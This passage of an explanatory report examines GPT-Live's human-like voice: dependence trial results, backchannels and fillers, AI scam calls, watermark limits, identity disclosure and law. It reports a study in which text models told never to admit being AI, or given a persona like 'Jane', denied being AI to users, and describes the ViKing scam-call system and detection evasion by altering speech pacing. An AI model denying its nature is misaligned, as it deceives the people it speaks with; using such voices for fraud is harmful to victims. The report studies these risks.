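| Problematic use (1–5) | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

For the same amount of use, people who talked to ChatGPT did very slightly better than those who typed, contrary to the expectation that a warmer voice creates more dependence.

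But people with the engaging voice also used ChatGPT about 42% longer each day than people with text. If longer use is harmful, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out one of the main ways a voice could do harm. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. The apparent advantages of voice also faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with people and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

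The trial can't show that long use caused these problems. Fang and colleagues assigned the type of voice at random but let people decide how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall changes during the month could have had other causes, such as holidays.

The trial is useful for GPT-Live mainly as a baseline. Its participants used a turn-based voice that never said "mhmm" while they were speaking, and they averaged just over five minutes a day. A Plus subscriber can now talk to GPT-Live for three hours. GPT-Live also did worse than its predecessor on real recordings involving emotional reliance, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A new trial could randomly assign people to GPT-Live or the older voice and compare the groups without adjusting for time spent talking, so that the results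 would include any harm from longer conversations.

Later research deals more with trust than with attachment. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Britain's AI Security Institute, cites a 2025 experiment by Voorveld and others in which speech adapted to the user's words was more persuasive than the same content in text. *From Fixed to Flexible* found that people trusted automation more after using the study's chatbot, and attributes part of the increase to human-like qualities. Trust based on a friendly manner is misplaced, since a voice can sound cheerful while giving a wrong train time.

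### The case for and against "mhmm" and "um"

Small, human-like responses such as "mhmm" give speakers a strong sense of security, according to the 凤凰网 report. That may help a nervous language learner finish a sentence.

Backchannels can also be adjustable and still convincing. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) added a small component to PersonaPlex that predicts when a backchannel should begin. A threshold determines how readily the model makes one. Human raters judged the model's backchannels to be on a par with real ones. A company with such a control could let users who dislike the sounds make them less frequent.

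Hesitations are harder to defend. An "um" helps when an answer takes a moment, because it signals that the speaker hasn't finished, but "let me check" does the same and is true. Listeners in Girard and colleagues' study preferred voices that spoke faster and paused less between clauses, both when judging humanness and when choosing whom to talk to. The study didn't test "um" itself, but it gives companies little reason to add pauses for charm.

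The main objection is that people use these sounds to recognise other humans. Listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study often said they judged a voice to be human because of its pauses and filler words, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the AI's scripts. Once AI voices hesitate too, hesitation no longer helps people tell the two apart, and those who still rely on it are worse off than if they ignored it.

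A backchannel can also mislead someone who knows it comes from an AI. OpenAI says that "mhmm" and "got it" let users know that ChatGPT is following along. Suppose a user asks for a table on the thirteenth, and GPT-Live mistakes this for "thirtieth" and says "got it". Between people, that would normally mean the listener had understood the date, so the user may be less likely to check it. Lavan and colleagues raise a broader worry, that people may share too much with a machine because they credit it with human empathy.

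Then there is fraud. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an experimental system that makes scam calls with a language model and a synthetic voice, and which got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. Such calls are cheap. At GPT-Live's API price, the voice for 1,000 two-minute calls costs:

1,000 × 2 × $0.05 = $100

OpenAI can suspend an account used for this, and a criminal may prefer a system that isn't monitored. But the sum shows why a convincing voice matters more now than it did when every call needed a human caller.

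These objections carry much less weight when the listener already knows an AI is speaking. An "mhmm" mostly makes conversation easier for someone who has opened ChatGPT and pressed the Voice button, but it may help convince someone who answers an unexpected call to believe a lie.

### Preset voices and copied ones

OpenAI limits GPT-Live in ChatGPT to predefined voices and has added safeguards against imitating a real person. These measures address fraud in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, which works because cloned voices are so convincing. In tests reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified an AI voice only about 60% of the time.

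Limiting GPT-Live to preset voices doesn't prevent fraud that works without imitating a specific person. A caller who claims to be from the tax office only has to sound like an official, because the victim doesn't know that official's voice. The limit also applies only to OpenAI's products, and Lavan and colleagues made their voice clones with a tool anyone could buy.

Preset voices may have the side benefit of being easier to recognise as AI, since many people will come to know them. In Li and colleagues' game, the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Someone who talks to the preset voice Maple every morning might well recognise it on the phone. This will help less as OpenAI adds more voices for developers.

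### Why a watermark doesn't help during a call

On 31 July 2026, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, to supported audio from GPT-Live in ChatGPT and the API. An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound that software can detect but people aren't meant to notice. OpenAI's public checking tool can now check supported audio files for it, and developers can build the check into their own software.

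This is useful for checking recordings. A journalist who receives a suspicious clip of a politician can upload it, and a positive result would be good evidence that OpenAI's software produced the sound. It is less useful during a phone call, because the person would have to record the call, save it in a suitable format and upload it, and by then they may already have given a scammer their card number.

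The phone network may also damage the watermark, because an ordinary line carries only a narrow band of frequencies and compresses the sound. OpenAI hasn't published how often its tool still detects the watermark after a phone call, or after someone plays the voice through a loudspeaker and re-records it.

A negative result means even less, because most other companies' voices don't carry OpenAI's signals. Take 1,000 suspicious recordings, of which 500 are AI-generated and 100 of those come from OpenAI. If the tool finds 90 of the 100 and never raises a false alarm, 910 recordings remain, and 410 of them are AI-generated:

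410 / 910 ≈ 45%

A negative result from the check only lowers the chance that a recording is AI-generated from 50% to 45%, so a user who took "no signal found" to mean "human" would often be wrong.

Software could instead listen for signs of a machine, whoever made it. Li and colleagues trained a model that correctly classified 96% of their test recordings, while people managed 73%. But they tested it on complete recordings and mostly on systems from 2025, and Gausen and colleagues call detection in live audio an unsolved problem. *FEND* (2026), a paper on AI systems that make phone calls, points out that an operator who wants to avoid detection can easily change the pacing of the speech. Software may also mistake a person for a machine, and the other side may then hang up on them.

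### Asking "Are you an AI?"

A caller who is unsure whether the voice is human can ask. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer that question truthfully whatever role they are playing. An AI playing a maths tutor could say yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", but would have to say that it is an AI when asked "Are you a human?" This approach needs no on-screen label and doesn't constantly remind people who enjoy role-play that they are talking to an AI.

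They tested how well existing models do this, with 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of instructions. For the two systems that they also tested by voice, GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, six different synthetic voices asked the questions. The results depended heavily on the instructions:

- As plain assistants, most models said they were an AI almost every time. EVI did so much less often.
- When they had a simple role, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most of the text models admitted it less than half the time.
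- When told never to say they were an AI, all the text models obeyed, and admitted it in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions didn't fix the last problem, and the rate stayed below 25%. GPT-4o was more honest in speech than in text, but the researchers didn't test GPT-Live. They also tested only single questions in English, not longer conversations in which a user might ask again. The role-play result is particularly relevant to GPT-Live's API, because developers routinely give the model a role. A business might ask for "Jane from reservations" without meaning to deceive anyone, and get an agent that denies being an AI.

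An honest answer to the question "Are you an AI?" doesn't help people who never ask it. A parent who hears what sounds like their child crying for help is unlikely to ask that first.

### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. It is obvious in the ChatGPT app, but it may well not be when an AI agent answers a restaurant's phone, so that agent should probably introduce itself as an AI.

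The same article requires companies to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set both duties to start on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to comply with the marking rule. OpenAI added its watermark two days before that date and may have done so because of the law, though it doesn't give this as a reason.

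The United States has no comparable federal law for AI conversations in general, and state laws are narrower. California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It was written for websites and social media and may not cover an ordinary phone call. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to identify their companion chatbots as AI if a reasonable person might take them for human.

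In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent before using them. The ruling applies to companies that use GPT-Live to call people, but not to those that use it to answer calls from customers.

Gausen and colleagues criticise the EU and Californian laws for giving little guidance on how to disclose an AI's identity in a live conversation. An announcement at the start of a call is easy to add, but someone who takes over the phone later won't have heard it. People also remember labels poorly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with text chats about political issues, 29.5% of participants who had seen no AI label later said they had seen one.

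In that experiment, 98% of the people without a label still knew they had talked to an AI, so labeling it gave people almost no new information. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them did make it less persuasive. Disclosing intent may have the same effect in a sales call from a pleasant synthetic voice, where "I'm an AI" leaves out that the company has instructed it to sell.
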